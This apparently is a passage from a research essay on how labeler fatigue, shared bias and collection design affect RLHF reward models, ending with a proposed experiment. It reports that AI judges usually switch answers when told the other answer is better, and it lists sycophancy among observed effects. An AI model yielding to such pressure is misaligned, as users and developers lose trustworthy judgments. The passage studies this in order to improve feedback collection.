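Degraded judgments may do little harm in practice if their errors are random, because developers collect many labels and random errors largely average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the reward model's accuracy on safety questions fell only from 89.7% to 88.5% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 87.8% when half were. But extra labels can't correct a bias that labelers share or make up for considerations that tired labelers overlook.

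Written principles make labels depend less on the labeler's mood. A labeler checking whether an answer reveals a home address, for example, has little to decide. People do follow such guidance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which training, and in some settings the wording of the question, brought people's choices closer to a chosen rule. Careless wording can therefore push labels in an unintended direction. Principles help least in contested cases, where labelers have to decide what counts as harm.

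AI feedback avoids human fatigue, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for it. But an AI judge may still have learned a bias from human labels, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that this bias could then pass from model to model with no person involved. AI judges also often change their answers when challenged. When Wu told models released in 2025 or earlier that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median rate of switching across 13 models was 91%. Newer models may switch less often.

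Later testing and further training can also catch or override a fault. But if the test questions come from the same labelers under the same conditions, a reward model that has learned their bias will look accurate. Wu found that statistical comparisons of several models could detect when as few as 10% of labels were reversed, but the comparisons required a reward model known to be clean. A few hundred judgments collected in short, calm sessions would give a developer an independent test.

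Asking labelers for reasons is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed the switch in only 18 of 200 cases, and in 42 others the reason they gave described the rejected answer. The page showed only one answer at that point, so a developer who asks for reasons should keep both answers and the recorded choice in view.

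### Which links researchers have observed

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Collection design changes moral judgments | Observed for repeated wrongs, case order and answer options; not tested for points on contested cases |
| Random or patterned label errors change the reward model | Observed with artificial errors |
| A small one-way moral lean in the labels changes the reward model | Derived from the Bradley–Terry formula |
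| A lean in the reward model changes the trained model's answers | Observed for sycophancy |
| Long sessions or points change the trained model's moral behavior | Derived by joining the other links |

A developer could test whether repetition changes people's judgments enough to affect reward models by having everyone judge cases in random order during one long session. The developer would train one set of reward models on the first third of each person's answers and another on the last third, with several training runs for each. Comparing two sets trained on random halves of the same answers would show how much reward models differ by chance.

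Each reward model would then pick the best of 64 answers to each of the same new prompts. Where the early and late models pick different answers, rested people would judge which answer is more harmful without knowing which model picked it. About 2,200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 53 to 47 split. To test the effect of points instead, the developer would randomly assign people to a form with or without points and train a set of reward models on each group's judgments.
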